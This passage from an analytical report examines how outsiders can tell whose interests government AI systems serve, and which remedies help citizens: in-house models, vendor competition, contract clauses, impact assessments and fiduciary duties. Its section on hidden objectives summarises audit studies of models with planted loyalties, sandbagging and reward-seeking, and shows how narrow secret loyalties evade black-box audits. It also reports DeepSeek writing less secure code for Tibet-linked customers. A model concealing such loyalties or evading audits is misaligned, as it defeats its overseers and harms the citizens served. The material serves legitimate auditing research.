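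## How can an outsider tell whose objective a system serves?

To find out whom a system serves, an outsider can start from what it does. Economists have long studied governments this way, taking a choice a government has made and working out how much weight on each group's interests would explain it. Looking for threats or payments can miss a party's influence, because a threat that nobody carries out leaves no record, and payments can be close to zero even when one party gets everything it wants.

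### What trade barriers revealed

In Grossman and Helpman's model of trade policy, a government values public welfare *a* times as much as lobbyists' contributions. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, use a simple version in which every industry has a lobby. If *t* is the tariff on an industry's goods, then

*t*/(1 + *t*) = (1/*a*) × (the industry's output ÷ imports) ÷ import elasticity.

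The elasticity is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 percent. If an industry produces four times as much as the country imports and the elasticity is 2, a 25 percent tariff implies that *a* is 10, and a 2 percent tariff implies that it is about 100. In this model, low tariffs are evidence that the government cares a lot about the public.

Goldberg and Maggi applied a fuller version of the model to American non-tariff trade barriers from 1983. They counted an industry as organised if its political contributions passed a threshold, and found that the pattern of protection broadly fitted the model. In the 1999 version of their paper, the estimated weights were about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, so a dollar of public welfare counted about as much as $50 of contributions. Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), in *Is Protection for Sale?*, also used American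 data and tested the model's predictions about lobbying as well as protection. They concluded that the model deserved serious consideration. Their estimate of *a*, the weight on welfare relative to contributions, was far higher, at around 3,000.

These numbers surprised readers because a government with such a high *a* should be very expensive to influence. If *a* is 50, lobbies must pay $50 for every dollar of harm to the public. But their actual contributions were small compared with the cost of protection. Goldberg and Maggi attributed their result to America's low barriers, which covered only about 13 percent of the average industry's products.

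Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) make the most damaging criticism in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*. They point out that neither study used the size of contributions to estimate the weight, so small contributions couldn't lower it. They cite another study that did use the amounts, for foreign lobbying in the United States, and found that the government valued contributions five times as much as welfare. They also simulated an economy in which nobody buys protection and organised industries get a quota when imports pass a set level. When they ran the standard calculation on this economy, the results looked like support for Grossman and Helpman. The method can therefore produce a weight even if the government never traded welfare against contributions.

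Gawande and colleagues got more believable numbers for 54 countries. Their estimates of *a* were above 50 only for places with almost no tariffs, such as Singapore. The estimates were 2.72 for India, 0.84 for Kenya and 0.17 for Ethiopia, and countries with low estimates also tended to have a reputation for corruption. Because lobbies' gains count twice in this model, Kenya's 0.84 corresponds to a λ (the flagging operator's weight on citizens' welfare) of 0.84 ÷ 1.84, or about 0.46. That is below 5/9, so such an operator would choose the broad rule. But the estimate comes from tariffs between 1988 and 2000, and may be a poor guide to how a ministry buys software today.

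In *Why is Trade Not Free?*, Adão, Becko and colleagues (2025) infer whom American trade policy favoured in 2017 by estimating whose earnings each tariff protected, without assuming a particular model of lobbying. They find that the policy gave a dollar of income for workers in clothing, vehicles and metals more than twice the weight of a dollar for the average American. Whether an industry lobbied explained about a fifth of the variation in these weights, while living in a swing state made little difference. They still have to assume that no change in trade taxes could have helped some Americans without hurting others.

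### From a rule back to a weight

The same reasoning applies to the three flagging rules. The vendor gains 1, 3 and 6 from the narrow, middle and broad rules, and the state gains 2, 5 and 7. Citizens gain 8 from the narrow rule and 5 from the middle rule, but lose 4 from the broad rule. If only the vendor and the state can bid, an outsider who sees the broad rule can infer that λ is at most 5/9. The middle rule implies that λ is between 5/9 and 5/3, and the narrow rule implies that it is at least 5/3.

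A second choice by the same operator can narrow the range of possible λ. Suppose that in another benefit programme, moving from the middle rule to the broad rule would give the vendor and the state 4 more and citizens 5 less. An operator who chooses the middle rule in the first programme and the broad rule in the second must have a λ between 5/9 and 4/5.

The outsider also has to know who could offer the operator rewards. If citizens could, the operator might have picked the middle rule even with a λ of zero. The rule would then be evidence of citizens' influence rather than the operator's concern for them.

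Outsiders can even use a threshold to estimate, in euros, how much weight a ministry gives to people's waits. In the first section's fraud screen, moving from the high to the middle threshold saves the ministry €160,000 and makes 7,400 more honest people wait. A ministry that deliberately chooses the middle threshold is therefore treating each of those waits as costing less than about €22. This is only an upper limit, because the ministry would choose the same threshold whether it put the cost at €21 or at zero.

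### Did the operator know?

All these inferences assume that the decision-maker knew what its choice would do. Suppose an operator has a λ of 1, which should lead it to choose the middle rule, but wrongly believes that the broad rule benefits citizens by 2, perhaps because it expects the savings to fund higher payments. It then values the broad rule at 15 and the middle rule at 13, so it chooses the broad rule. An outsider who knows that citizens actually lose 4 would conclude that λ is at most 5/9, mistaking the operator's false belief for less concern about citizens.

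Examining the rule alone can't show which of these explanations is correct. Showing the operator the true figures can provide more evidence. If it then switches to the middle rule, its belief was probably the problem. If it keeps the broad rule, it either cares less than it claimed or doesn't trust the figures. Internal records from the time of the decision can also help, as they did with Horizon. But an operator that didn't know the figures may still be at fault, since it can avoid measuring anything if it suspects bad news.

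An outsider's conclusion about whose objective a system serves also depends on their beliefs about who benefits. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) examines PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that was more likely to select indigenous households than others. Indigenous households also gained much more from the programme, and after accounting for this, the selection was consistent with giving them 11.7 percent less weight than other households. An outsider who assumed that all households gained equally could instead conclude that the programme favoured indigenous households.

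They could measure those gains because they had experimental data, including on the kinds of household the programme would normally leave out. A ministry could get similar evidence about a fraud screen by paying a random sample of flagged claims at once and checking them afterwards. Comparing those claimants with the flagged claimants who waited would show how much harm the delay caused.

### Changing one detail

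Tests on the system itself avoid some of these problems, because the tester controls the input. The simplest test is to submit the same case twice with one detail changed. A tester might change a claimant's nationality and see whether the fraud score changes, or give a chatbot the same bid under the vendor's name and then under a rival's. For a fixed scoring model, one pair shows whether the detail mattered in that case, but a language model's answers can vary, so the tester has to repeat each version many times.

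A paired test can still miss unfair treatment. If most members of a minority live in a few districts, a system can treat them worse based on their postcodes, and a test that changes only the nationality field won't reveal this.

A test can reveal a real difference without showing its cause. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 the same 50 programming tasks while varying the customer named in the system prompt. Serious security flaws appeared in 19 percent of the code when the prompt named no customer, and in 27.2 percent when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied.

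CrowdStrike ran the model on its own, without the filters on DeepSeek's website, so the behaviour must come from the weights. The refusals look like a trained restriction, because the model's reasoning sometimes contained a plan for a full answer, followed by a refusal. The flawed code is harder to interpret because each of the 121 versions of the prompt produced only 250 responses, so a few versions could differ from the baseline by eight points by chance. However, CrowdStrike reports a significant effect for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

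The effect, if real, may be unintentional. CrowdStrike says it can't establish the reason, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Communist Party values taught it to associate these names with something bad, and that this affected the code it wrote. A Tibetan bank would get the same unsafe software in either case, but deliberate sabotage would serve somebody's objective and a side effect might not. To tell them apart, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data, or copies of the model from before and after its political training.

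### Comparing two versions

An outsider can compare a national version of a chatbot with the global version. If the two run on the same underlying model but answer the same questions differently, localisation is a likely cause. The tester still has to think of the right questions, because a test about elections will miss a difference that appears only in answers about fishing rights.

Comparing two models' internals can reveal differences that nobody thought to ask about. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) trains a program to describe the internal activity of two models as combinations of recurring patterns, called features. The program reserves some features for each model alone and shares the rest between them. In a comparison of Alibaba's Qwen with Meta's Llama, it found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen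 and one for American exceptionalism only in Llama. Strengthening the Llama feature made Llama assert American superiority, and adjusting the Qwen feature changed how much Qwen censored sensitive subjects.

This is good evidence that the features affect the answers, but it doesn't establish who wanted them there, and neither model is a neutral standard for judging the other. The method also produces more false leads than older versions do, which Jiralerspong and Bricken accept because it misses less.

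### Looking for a hidden objective

The hardest case is a system trained to favour one party and hide the fact. Researchers study this by building such models and asking others to find out what is wrong with them.

In an Anthropic experiment from 2025, four teams investigated a model that secretly pursued high scores from the system used to train it. Three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's internals and training data.

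Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had an AI agent investigate them. By a generous standard, the agent counted as successful if any of its ten guesses was right. The best tools generated many varied prompts and let the agent write the start of a text for the model to continue, since the continuation might reveal the hidden behaviour. Tools for examining the models' internals helped the agent with some models and distracted it with others.

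In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a case closer to a foreign vendor's system by training small models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. A fixed set of questioning techniques never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. Audits can also produce false positives. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that hid their abilities mistakenly flagged all three that did not in its first attempt.

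| Experiment | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Internals and training data | 3 of 3 teams succeeded |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Questions and answers only | The 1 team failed |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus control over how a text begins | Up to 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat, plus internals | About the same as chat alone, on average |
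| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed questions, beneficiary unknown | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed questions, beneficiary known | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |
| Taylor and colleagues | No further training of the models | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | Further training allowed | 2 of 5 |

A clean audit provides only weak reassurance. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its chatbot has a hidden loyalty. If an audit detects hidden loyalties 35.5 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result should lower the ministry's estimate only to about 7 percent.

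It helps to know whom to suspect, and a foreign system has few likely suspects. An auditor can name the vendor, its home state and the host's ruling party in turn, and test similar names as a control. When Lamerton and Roger did this with full knowledge of the loyalty, their techniques exposed loyal behaviour in 18 percent of attempts for the right politician and 4 to 8 percent for others. Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than when they were common.

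### Who can let the tester in?

Access depends mostly on who holds the relevant layer of control.

| Test | What the tester needs | Who can usually grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a weight from a threshold | Alerts, outcomes and a measure of what delays cost | Host state, plus the vendor if it keeps the logs |
| Changing one detail | Permission to submit many test cases | Anyone can do it with a public chatbot; the host state for an internal system |
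| Comparing national and global answers | Use of both versions | Host state or vendor, if the national version is closed to the public |
| Comparing internals | The weights of both models | Vendor, unless it has published them |
| Auditing by chat | Many conversations with the exact version in use | Host state, within the vendor's usage rules |
| Auditing with internals or training data | Weights, or the data itself | Vendor |

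A host state that runs an open-weight model can let auditors examine the model's internals without asking the vendor. It usually can't give them the training data, because vendors that publish weights often keep the data private. If the vendor runs the model, even some tests that don't involve internals may need the vendor's help, because they require control over how the model's reply begins, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

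The vendor's home state may also restrict what an auditor can inspect. Under export controls, an American vendor might need a licence before showing a model's weights to a foreign auditor.

Citizens can compare a public chatbot's answers themselves, but testing a fraud screen this way would mean submitting two invented claims that differ only in nationality, which is fraud. For that test, the ministry has to provide a copy of the system that makes no payments.

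## Which arrangements make a system serve citizens better?

After an audit finds a bias, removing it requires someone with both the power to change the system and a reason to do so. Governments, companies and legal scholars have proposed many ways to arrange this. Most of these proposals give the host state more power, so they help citizens only if the state uses that power on their behalf.

### Running the model at home

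*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options for a government that wants a language model. It can pay a company for each request, rent a dedicated copy, or license a company's base model and tune it on its own data. It can also adapt an open-weight model or train one from scratch. Control increases roughly in that order, and so do the cost and the skill required. Some of the team led national projects in Singapore and Switzerland, but the paper doesn't recommend that every government build its own model.

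Training a model from scratch takes far more computing than adapting an existing one. Switzerland's Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights, took about 6 million hours of computing on specialised chips. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then switched to training existing open models further on text in Southeast Asian languages. Adapting a version of Meta's Llama into a SEA-LION model the same size as Apertus took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly an eightieth as many.

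An adapted model keeps any foreign norms that the ministry doesn't notice and correct. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out that updates, training on user feedback and links to outside services can gradually bring back dependence on foreign companies, even when a model is trained at home.

Domestic hosting helps most when the state holds the weights and operates the model itself. The American directive of June 2026 could not have switched off a copy that a foreign ministry already ran on its own machines.

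### A Portuguese comparison

In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that a government could run itself would give worse answers than the chatbot a large technology company supplies for Portugal's government portal. The portal covers more than 2,300 public services. Their chatbot uses Gervásio 70B, a Portuguese adaptation of Llama 3.3. Like the commercial chatbot, it looks up relevant pages from the portal before it answers.

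Each system received 292 questions, made up of 146 short questions and a wordier version of each. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 5 on its similarity to a reference answer. The tests also included 61 requests that a public chatbot should refuse.

| System | Short questions | Wordier questions | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with look-up | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| Commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
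| Gervásio 70B without look-up | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Gervásio 8B with look-up | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The top two systems are too close to rank, especially since the grader, Llama 3.3 70B, is the model from which Gervásio 70B was made and may give higher scores to answers worded like its own. The local system also failed completely on 6 percent of the questions it should have answered, because it misclassified them as outside its subject.

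It ran on ten graphics chips, which a national agency could surely afford, though the paper gives no budget. With 500 people using it at once, about one in twenty waited longer than 89 seconds for a short paragraph (100 tokens), so a busy service would need more chips.

A state therefore seems to lose little quality by running its own model to answer questions that a government website already answers. But the reference answers came from the portal, so the scores measure how faithfully a chatbot repeats what the government has published. If the portal omitted a benefit, a chatbot could omit it too and still get full marks.

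### When the ministry replaces the vendor

Lu and colleagues count control over how a model presents history, national identity and politics as an advantage of owning the model. The UAE, for example, could build the political line it reportedly wanted from OpenAI into its own Falcon models. Such control is reassuring in a country where people can object to how the government uses it. Their framework recommends consulting civil society to build trust, but none of its seven perspectives covers whether courts, journalists and voters can object.

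The three flagging rules show when removing a vendor helps. Suppose the state runs the fraud screen itself and values one unit of citizens' welfare at λ units of its own gain. The state no longer has to consider the vendor's wishes.

| λ | Rule when vendor and state both influence the choice | Rule when the state decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Broad | Broad |
| 2/5 | Broad | Middle |
| 4/5 | Middle | Middle |
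| 4/3 | Middle | Narrow |

Without the vendor, the state stops choosing the broad rule once λ passes 2/9 instead of 5/9. A state that cares somewhat about its citizens can therefore treat them better after it takes over. A state that doesn't care about them chooses the broad rule either way.

Removing the vendor can even hurt citizens. In the earlier variation where the vendor feared lawsuits in its home state, its influence produced the middle rule. If a state with λ of 0 then took the system in-house, it would switch to the broad rule, and citizens would lose 9 units. Microsoft's refusal to serve an Israeli surveillance unit was a weak protection, but a military that owned all its storage would not have faced such a refusal.

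The main reason to be wary of treating national control as a remedy in itself is that it transfers power from a vendor to a state, and citizens gain only if they have more power over the state than they had over the vendor. They usually do in a working democracy. This is much less clear where a system targets the ruler's opponents, as happened in Uganda and Zambia.

### Sovereignty as a product

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) examines how chip makers, cloud companies and model developers market independence from foreign vendors, though they can be foreign vendors themselves. NVIDIA, the American chip company, tells governments that every country needs to produce its own AI. It has promoted this idea in more than ten countries, and in India it has also trained over 100,000 developers, many of whom will presumably go on building with its products.

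American cloud companies offer "sovereign" clouds that keep European data in Europe. The companies can still cut off a customer, and American law can require them to hand over data. In 2025, France's digital minister called such partnerships "sovereignty-washing".

Yew and colleagues compare these offers with oil concessions in the twentieth-century Middle East. Foreign companies described themselves as partners in nation-building while keeping control of production and much of the profit. In the 1970s, new contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal authority, but many couldn't inspect the companies' operations closely enough to use it. A ministry that owns a data centre but can't examine the model or refuse an update would be in much the same position.

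The comparison suits chips and clouds better than open-weight models, because a vendor can't take back weights that a ministry has already copied. A buyer can test any "sovereign" offer by asking who can switch the system off, who can change it and who can read the data. If a foreign company can do all three, the state has bought only local hosting.

### Making vendors compete

Competition might help even if no vendor fully shares the user's aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to choose treatments. Each model's maker wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug.

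Suppose half the patients gain 10 from drug A and 6 from drug B, and the other half gain 6 from A and 10 from B. Each maker values a prescription at the patient's gain, plus 5 if it is for the maker's own drug and minus 5 if it is for the rival's.

| What the model recommends | Patients' average gain | Worth to maker A | Worth to maker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drug A | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| The better drug for each patient | 10 | 10 | 10 |
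| Always drug B | 8 | 3 | 13 |

If the doctor relies on a model from maker A that always recommends drug A, maker B can offer an honest model. The doctor switches, and maker B's result improves from 3 to 10. Maker A can't win the doctor back with biased advice, so the doctor ends up with honest advice although both makers would prefer to give something else.

This works because the makers' biases cancel out, so the average of their two values in each row equals the patients' gain. Collina and colleagues' general condition is that some weighted average of the makers' aims, with no negative weights, comes within ε of the user's interests for every possible outcome, after adding a constant if needed. In other words, the user's interests lie in or near the "convex hull" of the makers' aims, which is the set of all such weighted averages.

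Their Theorem 6 covers a user who evaluates every model and then uses only the best one. In any equilibrium, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, she loses at most 0.1.

Suppose a citizen did much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned company. Any maker could then win her business by offering what that company would offer. Since no maker gains by doing so in equilibrium, each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one that offer would produce. The current outcome must therefore also score at least as well on the weighted average of the makers' aims. But that average nearly matches her own interests, so she can't be losing much.

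Collina and colleagues also tested how easily a mixture of models can match a person. They prompted one model to act as an ordinary person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, then made 100 imperfect copies by rewording the prompt. The best weighted mixture of the copies had about 52 percent less error than the best single copy. For real people's film ratings, the best mixtures had 71 to 75 percent less error. In simulated markets with up to six makers, much of the benefit usually came from adding a second maker.

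Errors from reworded prompts tend to cancel out because they go in many directions. The biases of vendors that sell to governments may not, because these vendors all want contracts from the same ministry. If the ministry prefers the broad flagging rule, every vendor has reason to rank that rule above the narrow one. If they all do, any weighted average of their aims will too, and adding another such vendor would not help citizens, who prefer the narrow rule.

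The theorem also protects whoever chooses the AI model, so when a ministry chooses, competition should make the system serve the ministry better, whatever the ministry wants. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a single user, or many users with identical interests, who can judge the AI models correctly.

Citizens could choose their own AI system for some services, though not for fraud screening. For example, a government could pay for several competing benefits advisers and let each claimant pick one. A claimant may never learn that her adviser failed to mention a benefit, so an independent body would have to test the advisers and publish the results.

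### What a contract can require

A buyer can write its demands into the contract instead. The main European and American templates give the buyer quite different powers.

A European group of public buyers, working with the European Commission, updated its model AI clauses in March 2025. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, drafted its own clause in 2026. The American column below describes the early draft, as summarised by the law firm Gibson Dunn in *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* and by Subject to Inquiry in an article of the same title (2026).

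| Subject | EU model clauses for high-risk systems | Early GSA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary template | Required in GSA contracts for AI |
| Disclosure | Technical documents, and help with explaining individual results | Security incidents within 72 hours, then daily updates |
| Audit | Buyer may check that the vendor complies | Government may test for bias, truthfulness and safety by methods it keeps secret |
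| Permitted use | The contract describes the intended purpose | Irrevocable licence for "any lawful" use, overriding the vendor's own policies |
| Exit | Rules on who keeps which data, with the rest in the main contract | Government may suspend use or terminate |

The European clause on explanations helps citizens most. It requires a vendor to help the ministry tell an affected person which factors mattered most and what would have changed the result. For example, a claimant who learns that the system counted her nephew as a household member can dispute that specific point.

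The American draft mainly protects the government from its vendors. A licence for any lawful use would have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in the Pentagon's favour. Such a licence also removes a vendor's power to refuse uses that the law has not yet addressed. Secret tests are harder for a vendor to prepare for, but the secrecy also prevents the public from judging them.

Companies objected strongly. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that a revised draft from June drew more than 75 comments. Nvidia argued that federal agencies would lose access to open models because publishers of open-weight models, who may never see government data, couldn't meet the duties the clause would pass on to them. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't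 control. A trade coalition added that contractors can't guarantee a model's neutrality.

These companies profit from weaker terms, but their point about control is sound. A promise does little good if the party that signs it doesn't control the relevant layer of the system. For example, a platform company can promise to keep logs, but only the developer can say what was in the training data.

The June draft had already narrowed the clause to language models that process government data (PilieroMazza, 2026). GSA issued the clause at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause includes some changes industry groups had requested and was to take effect on 19 October. Some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

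GSA buys for one of the world's richest customers, and few host states could demand as much.

Ordinary AI contracts contain few provisions on transparency, fairness or accountability. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Standard boilerplate made up 77 percent of the provisions, while 5.3 percent concerned transparency and 2.4 percent concerned fairness and accountability. These shares don't measure how strong the protections are, since one good audit clause can matter more than many pages of boilerplate. But some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a protection left out at signing can be absent for years.

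Even if a contract has good clauses, usually only the ministry can enforce them, and it may prefer not to. The contract could let claimants enforce particular promises themselves. English law has allowed this since 1999, but commercial lawyers routinely exclude such rights from contracts.

### Assessments and the right to sue

The EU's AI Act will make many public bodies assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027. For older systems intended for public authorities, the Act sets a final deadline of August 2030.

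The high-risk list includes systems that help authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. That probably covers a benefits fraud screen but not a chatbot that only explains the rules. The public body must describe who could suffer harm, how staff will supervise the system and how people can complain, then send the results to a regulator.

The body that wants the system writes the assessment, and the duty does not require it to ask the people affected. The assessment could therefore become a form officials fill in after they have chosen a vendor. South Wales Police had written an assessment of its face recognition, and Edward Bridges had to go to court to establish that it was inadequate. In Kenya, a judge had to order the government to assess the risks of its identity cards. Assessments seem to change most when somebody outside the government can challenge them.

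Whether citizens can challenge a system in court depends on standing, the right to bring a case. Kenya's constitution lets people sue in the public interest, which helps when those harmed by a system may not know what happened to them. American federal courts are much stricter. In 2021, the Supreme Court heard a case about 8,185 people whom a credit company had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists or criminals. It allowed only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses to claim damages for those false reports. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but the court found that it had caused them no concrete injury.

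Under such a rule, a person on a faulty watch list might have to wait for an officer to stop her before she could sue. Letting organisations sue on behalf of a group would avoid some of this delay, as would a duty to tell people when a system has flagged them, with exceptions for genuine criminal investigations. Both measures put pressure on a ministry even if it doesn't care about the people it flags, because a lawsuit costs it money and takes up its attention.

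### A duty to everyone?

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, examines what the law governing people who act for others can contribute to AI. Under American agency law, an agent owes its principal loyalty. It may not secretly profit from the principal's business, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information. A similar duty for AI could require a system to disclose conflicts of interest or to justify how its actions help the user.

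That would directly address the travel assistants that hid sponsorship from customers. It would work badly for a fraud screen, because the user is a caseworker and a perfectly loyal system would serve the caseworker against the claimant. Kolt therefore argues that loyalty to a single user is too narrow, and points to trustees, whom the law can require to treat several beneficiaries impartially.

For example, a trust may pay its income to a widow for life and leave the rest to her children. A trustee who buys assets that pay well now but will soon be worthless favours the widow. Impartiality forbids this, though it doesn't require the trustee to give everyone the same amount.

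Critics doubt that such a duty can guide decisions when interests conflict. Kolt cites a warning by the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen that a fiduciary "with sharply opposed loyalties teeters on the edge of contradiction". For example, the narrow and middle flagging rules are each worth 10 to the state and the citizens together, but they split it differently, and a general duty to both parties doesn't determine which split is right. If the vendor also counts as a beneficiary, the middle rule has the larger total, so the answer depends on whom the duty covers.

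The duty of impartiality still rules out the broad rule, which gives the state and citizens only 3 between them and leaves citizens worse off. So impartiality is better at excluding bad decisions than at choosing among tolerable ones. Kolt does not settle who should benefit from an AI system, and notes that getting consent from every principal of a popular system would be nearly impossible.

Trust law also works because beneficiaries can take a trustee to court. Citizens could not enforce a duty on software this way, so the law would have to place the duty on the ministry and the vendor. Stating the duty as specific rules would help, such as never stopping a payment because of an alert alone.

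A government could avoid the contradiction by using separate systems. The ministry would keep its fraud screen, and the government would fund a second system that advises claimants and serves only their interests, much as opposing sides in court have separate lawyers. The second system would need its own budget and a vendor that doesn't depend on the same ministry for other work.

### The arrangements compared

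| Arrangement | Party it strengthens | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic hosting by a foreign vendor | Host state, slightly | Keeps data in the country | Vendor or home state can still cut off access |
| Open-weight model run by the state | Host state | Near-equal scores in Branco and colleagues' test | An unaccountable ministry gains control |
| National model trained from scratch | Host state | Apertus and early SEA-LION show that it is possible, not that citizens gain | High cost, and the state can build in its own line |
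| Competition among vendors | Whoever chooses the model | Collina and colleagues' theorem and small simulations | All vendors court the same ministry |
| Contract clauses | Buyer, and citizens if they can enforce them | Templates exist, but few provisions in the three American states concern fairness | The buyer doesn't enforce them, or a home-state order overrides them |
| Impact assessments | Citizens, if they can challenge them | Court cases in Wales and Kenya | Officials treat them as paperwork |
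| Standing to sue | Citizens, especially organised groups | Wins in several countries, often partial | Slow, costly and useless to people who don't know about the harm |
| Duty of loyalty | The person the system must serve | Long use among human agents, little test on AI | Protects the caseworker against the claimant |
| Duty of impartiality | Everyone on the list of beneficiaries | Long use among trustees, little test on AI | Doesn't settle close conflicts |
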